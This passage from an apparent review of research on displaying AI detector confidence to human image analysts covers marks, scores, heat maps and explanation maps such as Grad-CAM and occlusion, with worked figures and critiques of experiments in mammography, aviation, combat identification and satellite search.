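Mark size, like the presence of a mark, may not have caused the difference, since the software gives larger marks to more suspicious tissue. Size was still somewhat informative. The women without cancer in the table are a sample of the 9,781 in the study, and scaling them up gives a rough positive predictive value. About 2 in 100 women with a large mass mark had a marked cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 of those with a small one, so even a reader who fully understood the size code would have dismissed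 nearly all the large marks.

The current commercial program Lunit INSIGHT outlines or colours a suspicious region and gives it a score from 0 to 100%, where a higher score means that cancer is more likely. *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* compares it with an older system that marks findings with plain symbols. The study examines how well the software predicts the response to chemotherapy, so it doesn't test how the score affects readers.

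In their 2026 capsule endoscopy study, Miyazono and colleagues compared numbered boxes only with no boxes, so the effect of the number is unknown. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a numbered or coloured box with an otherwise identical plain one in an image search.

### Confidence displays for pilots

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which reports the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display, which recommends an action. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was wrong, they did worse than the pilots without an aid, particularly with the command display.

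McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested whether pilots would use such an aid better if they could see its confidence. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid based on a neural network. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw what Taylor calls a "confidence trend display", which showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

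Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Their reliance on the aid therefore changed in the desired direction, rather than simply rising or falling overall.

The finding is good evidence for showing confidence case by case in a changing situation, but weaker evidence for coloured boxes on still photographs. A pilot who picks the wrong remedy can feel the problem getting worse, whereas an analyst who accepts a false mark on a shed may never learn of the mistake. Falling confidence during an approach also gives the pilot new information, while a box on a still photograph shows one fixed score.

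Other experiments found no benefit. A doctoral project from 2012 compared several ways of displaying a decision aid's confidence and found no effect of display type on trust. Participants also performed no better with the displays than without them. The project recommended always including a control group with no confidence display, which some earlier studies lacked.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar result for people managing uninhabited vehicles with an automated adviser. Information about the adviser's confidence did not improve accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability ratings. The paper contrasts this with the benefits of graded alarms in the simulated chemical plant, where participants also did sums. It suggests, as an idea for future experiments, that people with only one task can examine every case, while those with a second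 task may have less time to check advice and so depend more on a quick sign of its quality. This explanation is plausible, and it would favour coded markers for analysts with many photographs and little time.

### Reliability and threat scores for soldiers

In combat identification, a soldier has to decide whether a person is a friend or an enemy. One kind of system has an interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. A reply means the person is a friend. No reply may mean an enemy, or a friend whose equipment has failed, so the soldier needs to know how often the person is a friend when there is no reply.

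Researchers have used response bias to test whether telling people how reliable such an aid is changes how they depend on it. A more reliable warning should lower the criterion for judging someone an enemy. For an observer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make the fewest errors, the best criterion, c, is 0 if half of the silent people are enemies and about −0.7 if 80% are. Someone whose criterion stays the same in both cases is ignoring the information about reliability.

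Gardony and colleagues tested a score that changed as the target came closer. In virtual reality, 36 soldiers (29 in the analysis) watched a figure in uniform walk towards them from 50 or 75 metres away. They had to identify it as friend or enemy by its camouflage, which blended the two sides' patterns to varying degrees. They also had to watch the windows of nearby buildings for a civilian.

A box surrounded the figure in all three conditions. It appeared alone in one, with a bar above it in another, and with a row of ten dots in the third. Both the bar and the dots showed the estimated threat on a scale from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

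The bar and the dots had little effect on the overall error rate, but they changed the pattern of errors for distant figures in unmixed camouflage. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling such a figure an enemy, and about 18% of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friend" calls. With the bar, both error rates were 39%. With the dots, the rates were 33% for "enemy" calls and 37% for "friend" calls.

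Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the display when the target is hard to see, since the shift did not occur with nearby figures. If so, the added trust did not help, because errors on "enemy" calls are the ones that lead soldiers to shoot their own side. But the estimates are rough. The published interval for the bar's 39% runs from 1% to 22%, which must be a misprint, and the intervals for the other conditions are wide.

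### Can a confident wrong marker do more harm than a plain one?

An analyst who sees a plain box around a shed may look, decide that it is a shed and move on. If the box is labeled "94%", the analyst may doubt that judgment. Showing confidence would then make the detector's most confident mistakes more persuasive.

The objection may be right about a single marker and still be wrong about the whole set. Suppose a detector draws 100 marks, 40 with a score of 0.90 and 60 with a score of 0.20, and is well calibrated. Then 48 marks are correct and 52 are false, but only 4 of the false ones have the high score. Suppose also that observers can't judge the image themselves and accept marks at the rate they expect them to be right, as many people do with alarms. The table compares this case with an overconfident detector, for which only 60% of the marks labelled 0.90 are correct. Observers with plain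 marks have learned the true overall rate, while those with coded markers believe the labels:

| | Correct marks accepted | False marks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, plain marks | 23 | 25 |
| Calibrated, coded markers | 35 | 13 |
| Overconfident, plain marks | 13 | 23 |
| Overconfident, coded markers | 24 | 24 |

When a calibrated detector's marks show their scores, observers accept half as many false marks overall, although they are nearly twice as likely to accept a false mark with a high score. With the overconfident detector, showing scores no longer reduces the number of false marks accepted. It still leads observers to accept more of the correct marks, because even inflated scores rank the better marks higher.

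Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, provide the most direct evidence on how stated confidence affects false reports. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. After each image, an aid showed its confidence that a target was present as a coloured bar labelled 75% (red), 50% (orange) or 25% (yellow). The aid was calibrated, so each percentage matched the share of those images that contained a target. The students then answered and learned whether they were right.

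The table shows the results for the clearer images, with 24 images at each level. The last column follows from the other figures:

| Stated confidence | "Target" answers, of 24 | False alarm rate | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18.4 | 63% | 70% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 40% | 62% |
| 25% | 8.2 | 26% | 70% |

Without the aid, the false alarm rate was 36%. In poorer images, it rose from 57% without the aid to 81% when the aid was 75% confident. Spain and Bliss compare this rise to automation bias.

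The results for the clearer images suggest that the participants gave the aid's confidence too little weight rather than too much, at least if a false alarm is no worse than a miss. A student who ignored the radar image and answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25% would have been right 75% of the time at both levels, more often than the participants were. But that student would also have had a false alarm rate of 100% at the 75% level, and for a soldier about to fire, a false alarm can be much worse than a miss.

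Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although both groups received equally accurate advice. The description made no significant difference in the clearer images. In the poorer ones, when the aid was 50% confident, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images and had a false alarm rate of 68%, compared with 12.8 images and 58% for students with the "obsolete" aid. People can therefore find the same confidence value more persuasive when they think its source is more advanced, and a vendor's claims could have that effect on an analyst.

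These studies do not show how a confident false marker compares with a plain one. Spain and Bliss gave advice about whole images and had no plain mark as a control, Gilbert and colleagues had no plain marks either, and the experiments with coloured rings combined correct and false marks in one AUC. A direct test would show comparable observers the same false mark on the same image, either plain, with a low score or with a high score. It would also need correct marks in all three versions, because a display that makes people reject false marks may also make them reject faint trucks.

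## Heat maps built from detector scores

A score map also shades a truck that colour-coded boxes leave out because it scored just below the threshold. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) compared shading with boxes and other all-or-none marks in seven online experiments, three of them with satellite photographs. They expected that observers could learn to trust an imperfect detector if they saw how strong each score was, and that a tint that attracts the eye in proportion to the score would combine well with the observers' own search.

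### From patch scores to a red tint

The targets in the satellite photographs were McDonald's restaurants in the United States, whose coordinates are public. The researchers collected 2,992 photographs with a restaurant and about ten times as many without one, all from near a restaurant so that the roads, trees and buildings looked similar. They converted the photographs to greyscale because image analysts work almost exclusively with such images. Each photograph was 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and had at most one restaurant, which fitted, with part of its car park, into a square of about 100 by 100 pixels.

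The software shaded a photograph in four steps:

1. A neural network examined a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and estimated the probability that it contained at least part of a restaurant.
2. The software gave this score to the pixel at the centre of the patch and did the same for every other patch. A photograph has about 812,000 overlapping patches of this size. Pixels in the outermost 50 rows and columns got no score, because no complete patch is centred on them.
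3. A Gaussian filter smoothed the scores by replacing each one with an average of the scores around it, in which nearby scores counted most. The filter had a standard deviation of 50 pixels.
4. The software described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. It set the hue to red, kept the original lightness, and made the saturation equal to the smoothed score.

A mid-grey roof, for example, has red, green and blue values of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smoothed score of 0.8 changes them to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a strong red. A score of 0.1 changes them to 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45, which still looks almost grey. The walls, shadows and parked cars stay visible under the tint because their lightness does not change.

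Kneusel and Mozer's boxes came from the same smoothed scores. The software found the highest score in the photograph, drew a red square of 100 by 100 pixels around it, and set the scores in the surrounding 150 by 150 pixels to zero. It repeated this until the highest remaining score was below 0.5. Each photograph had 2 to 15 boxes, with an average of 6, and at most one could be correct.

The network produced so many false boxes because it scored hundreds of thousands of overlapping patches, and each could cause a false alarm. It was very good at judging single patches, with an AUC of 0.992. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 88.6% of the patches with a restaurant and correctly cleared 99.5% of the others. If a photograph consisted of 100 separate patches, the network would wrongly mark about one patch in every two photographs.

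### Four experiments with arrays of digits

Before turning to photographs, Kneusel and Mozer tested whether people could use graded shading at all. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, searched for the digit 2 in a grid of handwritten digits on a pale blue background. A program simulated the detector by drawing a random score for each digit, with 2s more likely to get higher scores. The researchers varied how well the scores separated the 2s from the other digits. Digits with high scores appeared dark, and those with low scores appeared faint.

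| Experiment | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Find ten 2s among 100 digits within 15 seconds | The better the simulated detector, the faster the search |
| 2 | 37 | Find one 2 among 49 or 100 digits | Each additional digit added 29.6 ms to the search without shading, 20.6 ms with a detector d′ of 1.05, and 16.2 ms with a d′ of 2.56 |
| 3 | 41 | As in experiment 1, with graded or two-level shading | Participants found targets faster with graded shading |
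| 4 | 31 | Find up to two 2s and decide when to stop | Better detectors led to faster search and, in grids with two targets, fewer misses |

In the first experiment, shading seemed to help even when the detector's d′ was only 0.75. Participants found their eighth target after 10.7 seconds with shading and 11.4 seconds without it. But the time to find five targets did not differ reliably, and Kneusel and Mozer admit that they searched the data for an effect.

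The third experiment isolated the effect of grading better than the others. Both displays varied the darkness of the digits, but the two-level display used one dark shade for digits that scored above 0.5 and one faint shade for the rest. Graded shading was better by 0.22 to 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the detector and when the measurement was taken. These are small to medium effects, found with weak detectors (d′ between 0.75 and 1.25).

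In the fourth experiment, random shading appeared to make search worse than no shading. Useful shading did not significantly change how long people took to decide that a grid was empty. A 2 is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so the digit experiments provide little evidence about targets that resemble their surroundings.

### Searching satellite photographs for restaurants

In the fifth experiment, every photograph contained a restaurant, and 84 people clicked until they found it. A buzzer sounded after each wrong click. Each person used two of the three displays, on different sets of photographs, so 28 people compared each pair. Those who compared shading with no aid took 5.4 seconds with shading and 9.7 without. Those who compared shading with boxes took 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 with boxes. The average number of wrong clicks per photograph was 3.6 with shading, 6.1 with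 boxes and 7.6 with no aid. The difference between boxes and no aid was not significant.

People also found high-scoring restaurants sooner than low-scoring ones. The correlation between score and search time was −0.43 with shading, −0.25 with boxes and −0.09 with no aid. Shading therefore conveyed more of the detector's confidence than boxes did.

The sixth experiment added photographs without a restaurant, and participants could press a button to say that there was none. Ninety people each searched 36 photographs, 12 with each display, and two thirds of the photographs contained a restaurant. The buzzer still sounded after a wrong click.

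| | No aid | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Time spent on photographs without a restaurant | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |

All three differences in detection were statistically significant. People searched empty photographs significantly longer with shading than with boxes or no aid, perhaps because they checked faintly tinted places that the box version left unmarked.

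The experiment also tested whether an aid makes people miss the targets it does not mark. About 24% of the restaurants scored below 0.5 and so had no box. Participants found these about as often with boxes elsewhere in the photograph as with no aid, and significantly more often with shading than with either. Kneusel and Mozer had expected boxes to make people miss more of these restaurants, as boxes had done with unmarked targets in mammography. They think shading might help people find marked targets without harming their search elsewhere.

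That conclusion rests on few observations. Each person saw eight restaurants with each display. About two of these would have scored below 0.5, and some people saw none that low. The analysis also grouped a restaurant that scored 0.45 with one that scored 0.02, although the heat map visibly tints the first and leaves the second grey. It remains unknown whether shading elsewhere in the photograph draws attention away from a target that stays grey.

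The buzzer was another weakness, because people could click on one box after another until it failed to sound, without recognising a restaurant. In the seventh experiment, 90 other people could choose only one location per photograph and learned whether they were right after submitting their answer. They found 18% of the restaurants with no aid, 29% with boxes and 34% with shading. These rates are less than half of those in the sixth experiment, so much of the earlier success probably came from repeated clicking. The advantage of shading over boxes was still significant (p = 0.039).

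According to the paper, both aids also led people to report a restaurant in more of the photographs that had none. The difference between the aids was not significant.

To combine the hits and false alarms, Kneusel and Mozer had to decide how many chances for a false alarm an empty photograph offers. They treated it as 100 independent patches, so that

patch false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − photograph false-alarm rate)^(1/100)

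Someone who reports a restaurant in 20% of the empty photographs therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 0.22% per patch. The researchers then calculated d′ in two ways, once from everyone's answers together and once for each person separately:

| | All answers together | Average of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1.90 | 2.07 |
| Boxes | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Shading | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| Detector alone | 1.97 to 2.19 | 2.08 to 2.20 |

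Measured by d′, people aided by either shading or boxes did better than people alone or the detector alone. The difference between shading and boxes was marginally significant (p = 0.057). Each person's d′ came from only eight photographs with a restaurant and four without. As a result, many people had hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 1, and the researchers had to adjust the counts. A different adjustment gave p = 0.045 for the same comparison.

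The published figures are inconsistent, however. With a detection rate of 18%, a d′ of 1.90 implies that people without an aid reported a restaurant in about 22% of the empty photographs. The same calculation gives about 11% for boxes and 9% for shading, which would mean that the aids halved false alarms. Either the d′ values or the statement that the aids raised false alarms seems to be wrong. If false alarms rose from 22% without an aid to, say, 30% with shading, the d′ for shading would be about 2.3 instead of 2.7. That would still be higher than with no aid, but whether shading was better than boxes would depend on small differences in their false-alarm rates.

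### Would trained analysts benefit?

The experiments show that untrained people can use graded scores in a natural photograph, even though the scores come from a real network that makes realistic errors. Kneusel and Mozer describe their participants as relative novices at this search and leave open how much experts would gain and whether they would do better with shading than with boxes.

An expert has less room for improvement than someone who finds 18% of the targets. Experts may also respond differently to marks. The radiologists in the eye-tracking study by Matsumoto and colleagues read for longer when boxes marked the findings correctly, whereas the restaurant searchers became faster. A radiologist still has to decide whether a marked finding is a tumour, but someone who has found a McDonald's can stop searching.

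Kneusel and Mozer suggest that people and the network worked well together because the network was good at fine details of roofs and car parks, while people knew that the target restaurants tend to stand on major roads. Experts may have more of this knowledge that the detector lacks. An analyst, for example, knows much more about where a missile launcher could be parked.

Whether shading is worth the extra time also depends on how common targets are. Two thirds of the photographs in the last two experiments contained a target, so the extra time people spent on empty ones added little to the total. If only 1 photograph in 100 had a target, and the times and detection rates from the sixth experiment still held, shading would take 1.7 seconds longer than boxes on each of the 99 empty photographs, nearly three minutes in all, and find 0.08 more targets. That is about 36 minutes of extra searching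 per additional target, or about 12 minutes when shading is compared with no aid. These figures leave out the time that shading saves on photographs with a target. They may also overstate detection rates, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

It is also uncertain whether grading explains the heat maps' advantage over boxes. The heat maps shaded an area of the picture in red, while the boxes only outlined one, so the displays differed in more than the amount of information. A uniform red tint wherever the score exceeded 0.5 would have separated the effect of grading from the effect of shading, but none of the satellite experiments included one. The third digit experiment and the coloured rings of Cunningham and colleagues suggest that grading explains some of the advantage, but probably not all of it.

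Finally, 100 of the 289 people who enrolled in the fifth experiment quit, and the researchers excluded another 105 for switching to a different browser window. Those who remained may have been unusually attentive, which would make them more like professionals in attention, though not in skill.

### Outlines and heat maps on chest X-rays

A later comparison with trainee radiologists, *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), used chest X-rays of 249 emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms. With the help of CT scans of all the patients, an experienced radiologist judged that 162 of the X-rays showed a significant abnormality. The chest X-ray version of Lunit INSIGHT searched the X-rays for nodules, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and infiltration (abnormal material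 in the lung tissue), and displayed each finding that scored at least 15%.

The readers saw the findings in one of three formats:

- The outline format traced the edge of the finding without colour and printed the score beside it.
- The heat-map format coloured the finding, with red for high scores and blue for low ones.
- The combined format showed the colours, the outline and the number.

Five radiologists in their first to third year of training read all the X-rays three times, at least a month apart, with the formats in random order.

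| | Outline | Heat map | Both | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays correctly identified | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Individual abnormalities found | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |
| Normal X-rays correctly cleared | about 89% | about 89% | about 89% | 70.1% |
| All X-rays judged correctly | 75.2% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.8% |

Readers found significantly more individual abnormalities with the heat map or the combined format than with the outline. They also identified more abnormal X-rays with the combined format than with the outline, about five more patients out of 162 per reader. The heat map and the outline did not differ significantly on that measure, and no difference between the heat map and the combined format was significant.

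The result is in the same direction as those of the satellite experiments, but the study did not compare graded with binary marks, because the outline came with a number giving the exact score. The heat map probably helped because colour on a grey picture attracts attention, as Hong and colleagues suggest. It left everything below 15% uncoloured, so it was not a full score map.

With every format, the detector alone found more abnormalities than the readers using it. Even with the combined format, readers failed to report at least 13.9% of the abnormalities even though the detector had found them. Hong and colleagues infer that readers rejected many of the detector's correct findings, and that increasing readers' trust in the detector may matter as much as improving it.

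But copying the detector would not have made the readers more accurate overall. The detector gave a false alarm on about 26 of the 87 normal X-rays, and the readers on about 9. Treating the results as ordinary hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 1.5 for the detector and between 1.7 and 1.8 for the readers. The readers separated normal from abnormal X-rays slightly better but required more evidence before calling one abnormal. The detector's lower threshold would be preferable if missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, as it may be for an emergency patient.

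The study also had no condition without the detector, so it cannot show how much any format helped. The five readers were co-authors of the paper and may have had expectations about the formats. The differences between formats were small compared with the detector's lead over the readers in finding abnormalities, which was at least 13 percentage points with every format.

Three of the five readers liked the combined format best, although they also rated it the most tiring to look at. Such preferences are a poor guide to performance. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) found that the way software presented its results affected how well radiologists detected lung nodules and masses, but the radiologists' preferences did not match their performance.

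### Opacity and colour scale

A heat map can hide the very object it points to. One common way to draw a map is to lay a coloured layer over the picture and mix the two. If the opacity of the layer is α, each displayed pixel is

(1 − α) × picture + α × colour

Suppose a truck has a brightness of 0.45 and the ground around it 0.55. A heat map laid over the image at an opacity of 0.2 reduces the difference from 0.10 to 0.08, and an opacity of 0.5 reduces it to 0.05, which makes a faint truck much harder to recognise. A heat map with uniform opacity also dulls places where the detector found nothing. Making the opacity rise with the score keeps those places clear, but the heat map is then most opaque where the analyst most needs to see detail.

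Changing the saturation, as in the restaurant photographs, avoids most of this loss, but very light and very dark pixels can hold little colour in that colour system. A score of 0.8 turns a mid-grey pixel strongly red but leaves a nearly black one nearly black, so a truck in deep shadow could get a high score and hardly any tint. The method also needs a greyscale picture, since red roofs in a colour photograph would look like detections.

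The display in the digit experiments lowered the contrast of digits with low scores, so a digit that scored close to zero almost disappeared into the background. This speeds up search when the detector is right, but it makes a target with a low score harder to see than it would be with no aid. In the satellite photographs, however, a low score left the original pixels unchanged.

A colour scale also affects how much attention weak scores get. Hong and colleagues suspect that readers neglect findings coloured blue for low confidence, some of which deserve more attention because the program's confidence does not properly reflect the probability of an abnormality. They see the plain outline as a partial remedy because it looks equally strong for every score, but their readers found the fewest abnormalities with the outline alone.

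At the other end of the scale, strong colours can persuade. *AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, shows an X-ray that a thoracic radiologist with 16 years of experience had first read as normal. The software's map, which changes from blue to red as a nodule becomes more probable, marked a suspected cancer with a score of 89%. The radiologist changed the decision after seeing the output. A single case cannot show whether the map, the number or a second look at the X-ray was responsible.

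Between the extremes, the designer must choose how quickly the colour strengthens as the score rises. In the restaurant photographs, saturation was equal to the score. Kneusel and Mozer think that curved relationships might work better for some detectors and displays. If saturation is the square of the score, scores of 0.3 and 0.9 give saturations of 0.09 and 0.81. Like a higher threshold, this fades weak false alarms but also weakly scored targets. If saturation is the square root of the score, the same scores give 0.55 and 0.95. Like a lower threshold, this makes faint targets visible but covers much of the picture in red.

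### Smoothing width

Smoothing removes isolated specks, but it also lowers the peaks of small targets. The table shows the highest score that remains when every pixel in a square block scores 1.0, everything around it scores 0, and a Gaussian filter smooths the map:

| Width of the block | Filter of 25 pixels | Filter of 50 pixels | Filter of 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
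| 100 pixels | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 200 pixels | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The 50-pixel filter that Kneusel and Mozer used would reduce a block 100 pixels wide to a peak of 0.47, just below a threshold of 0.5 for drawing a box. Their network responded to any patch that contained part of a restaurant, so a restaurant could produce a block up to about 200 pixels wide, which would keep a high peak. A detector that responds only within a 40-pixel truck would lose nine tenths of its score with the same filter, however high the original score was.

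Wide filters also merge neighbouring points. Two equally strong points closer together than twice the filter's standard deviation blend into a single peak halfway between them. With a standard deviation of 50 pixels, two small trucks parked 80 pixels apart would produce one red spot, reddest over the empty ground between them. A box drawn from that map would show one vehicle instead of two, in the wrong place.

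Researchers who draw heat maps of where people look must also choose how much to blur them. According to *An Exploratory Eye-Tracking Study of Breast-Cancer Screening Ads*, the convention is to blur gaze positions by about one degree of visual angle, roughly the area that people see sharply. The paper also recommends reporting the setting, because changing it can change the results. Detector maps have no comparable convention. A filter matched to the smallest target of interest is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves more specks than a wider one.

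### One colour scale per picture or one for all

Software can assign the strongest colour to the highest score in each picture, or it can use one fixed scale for every picture. The table applies both methods to the first farm photograph and to an invented photograph of an empty field:

| Place | Detector score | Saturation on a fixed scale | Saturation scaled to each photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
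| Farm: truck | 0.92 | 92% | 100% |
| Farm: shed | 0.61 | 61% | 66% |
| Farm: hay bales | 0.35 | 35% | 38% |
| Field: rock | 0.12 | 12% | 100% |
| Field: puddle | 0.06 | 6% | 50% |

Scaling the colours separately for each photograph hardly changes the farm photograph but makes the rock look as suspicious as the truck. If targets are rare, most photographs contain none, and the analyst will see a bright false spot in nearly every one of those. The colours also depend on what else is in the picture, so the shed would turn fully red if the truck drove away, even though the shed's score had not changed.

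*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) uses maps to explain a classifier's decisions. It scales each map to its own range, and warns that the map therefore shows where the relevant areas are but not how relevant they are. It also blanks the lowest 80% of the values. The same rule applied to detector scores would always colour about a fifth of the picture, even if every score were close to zero.

The restaurant experiments used a fixed scale, which lets the analyst compare photographs and recognise an empty one. A fixed scale works poorly when the detector's scores are generally low, perhaps because the pictures come from a different season or sensor than its training images. A real target might then score only 0.2 and get a tint that nobody notices. Scaling the colours to each photograph would make that target visible, but it would also highlight the strongest false alarm in every other picture.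 A designer could use the fixed scale by default and let the analyst stretch it for a particular picture, with a legend that shows the current range.

### A switch to turn the map off

An analyst who can switch the heat map off can examine the same pixels with and without the colour, which no single opacity setting allows. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* describes software for pathologists who examine skin samples. Its designers asked specialists for advice and left out heat maps to avoid covering relevant parts of the slide. Instead, the software circles the regions it used, and shows the circles only after the pathologist opens the overlay from a menu.

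A switch is easy to add, but its benefit depends on when people use it. If the map is on from the start, the analyst has already seen the red spot, and switching the map off reveals the original pixels but can't provide an unprompted first look. None of the seven experiments on soft highlighting let people switch the shading off, and the X-ray study did not compare maps with and without a switch. These studies therefore don't show whether people with a switch would check the original pixels more carefully or leave the map on throughout.

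## Heat maps that explain a classifier's decision

A score map needs a detector that scores each part of an image separately, and training one usually requires images on which people have marked every target. Many classifiers are trained only on whole-image labels, such as "truck" or "no truck", and give each image a single score. Developers often use an explanation map to indicate where the target is. This map shows which parts of the image influenced the score and needs no extra labelling, but its colours do not measure how likely a target is at each place.

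### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described a method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. Filters this deep in the network tend to respond to parts of objects, such as wheels. Grad-CAM combines the grids into one heat map in four steps:

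1. The software takes the network's score y for one class, such as "truck".
2. For each cell of each feature map, it calculates how much y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over all Z cells of feature map k, which gives that feature map a single weight, α_k.
4. It multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero.

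If A_k(i, j) is the number in one cell of feature map k, the two formulas are

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k(i, j)), summed over all feature maps

Suppose a network has only two filters. One responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2:

| Place | Wheel filter | Grass filter | Weighted sum | Brightness on the map |
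|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tractor | 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open field | 0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |

The tractor is bright because it has wheels, and wheels raise the score for "truck". Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because they probably belong to other classes. When they kept them, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target and located it less well.

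The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer had a grid of 14 by 14 cells. If the software shrinks a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photograph to fit such a network, each cell covers about 71 by 71 pixels of the original. Two small trucks parked 50 pixels apart can fall into the same cell. The software then stretches the grid smoothly over the photograph, which makes the map look more detailed than it is.

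### Occlusion

Occlusion tests a classifier using only its inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. One picture showed a Pomeranian dog with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

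Suppose a classifier gives a farm photograph a score of 0.90 for "military truck", and the software covers one place at a time. The scores are invented:

| Covered place | Score | Drop, shown as brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Tyre tracks in the field | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Shed | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Pond | 0.90 | 0 |

The map is brightest on the tyre tracks, where there is no truck. It still correctly shows how the classifier works, because the classifier depends more on the tracks than on the truck.

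An occlusion map can also be dark where there are targets. If the photograph contains two trucks and either is enough for a high score, covering either one alone might lower the score only from 0.90 to 0.89. Both trucks would then be almost dark on the map, although covering them together might lower the score to 0.10.

Occlusion is slow because the classifier must run once for every position of the square. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time takes 625 positions to cover a 224 by 224 pixel image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports about 45 seconds per occlusion map and less than 0.2 seconds for each of three variants of Grad-CAM.

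The two methods often highlight different places. Selvaraju and colleagues compared them on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean both ranked the areas of a photograph in the same order. Three competing methods agreed even less with occlusion, with correlations of 0.168 to 0.220. An analyst could therefore see quite different explanations of the same decision depending on which method the software uses.

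### A bright map for a class the classifier has rejected

Grad-CAM can draw a map for any class, including one to which the classifier assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a picture of a dog and a cat, after which the network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner" and practically zero to the dog and the cat. The Grad-CAM maps for those two classes still located the animals.

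A heat map for "truck" may light up part of a photograph that scored close to zero for "truck". Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness against manipulated pictures, but it could be a drawback for an analyst. Stretching each map's colours to its own range would make the bright spot more convincing. A designer can avoid this problem by showing the score beside the map, or by showing no map when the score is below a threshold.

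### Tests of whether a map depends on the classifier

An explanation map is faithful if its bright areas are the ones that affected the classifier's score, and it localises well if those areas cover the target. A faithful map can localise badly, as it should when the classifier responds to tyre tracks instead of the target.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that any faithful map should pass. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same after either change, it cannot explain what the network learned.

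Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative values, produced almost the same maps when the weights were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. These maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses neither a trained network nor data. For two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, so a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

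These results cast doubt on an earlier experiment in which Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the maps help people trust the better network. But both methods later failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so the workers may have been responding to differences in the networks' architecture rather than in what the networks had learned.

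Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the network, which is a weak requirement. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to maps that explain detectors instead of classifiers.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* uses a stricter test on software that identifies AI-generated or AI-edited photographs. The researchers blurred the areas that a map ranked highest and measured how far the detector's score fell. A map passed only if the score fell more than it did with a random map. They tested 15 heat-map methods, along with a blob in the centre of the picture and a map of the picture's edges.

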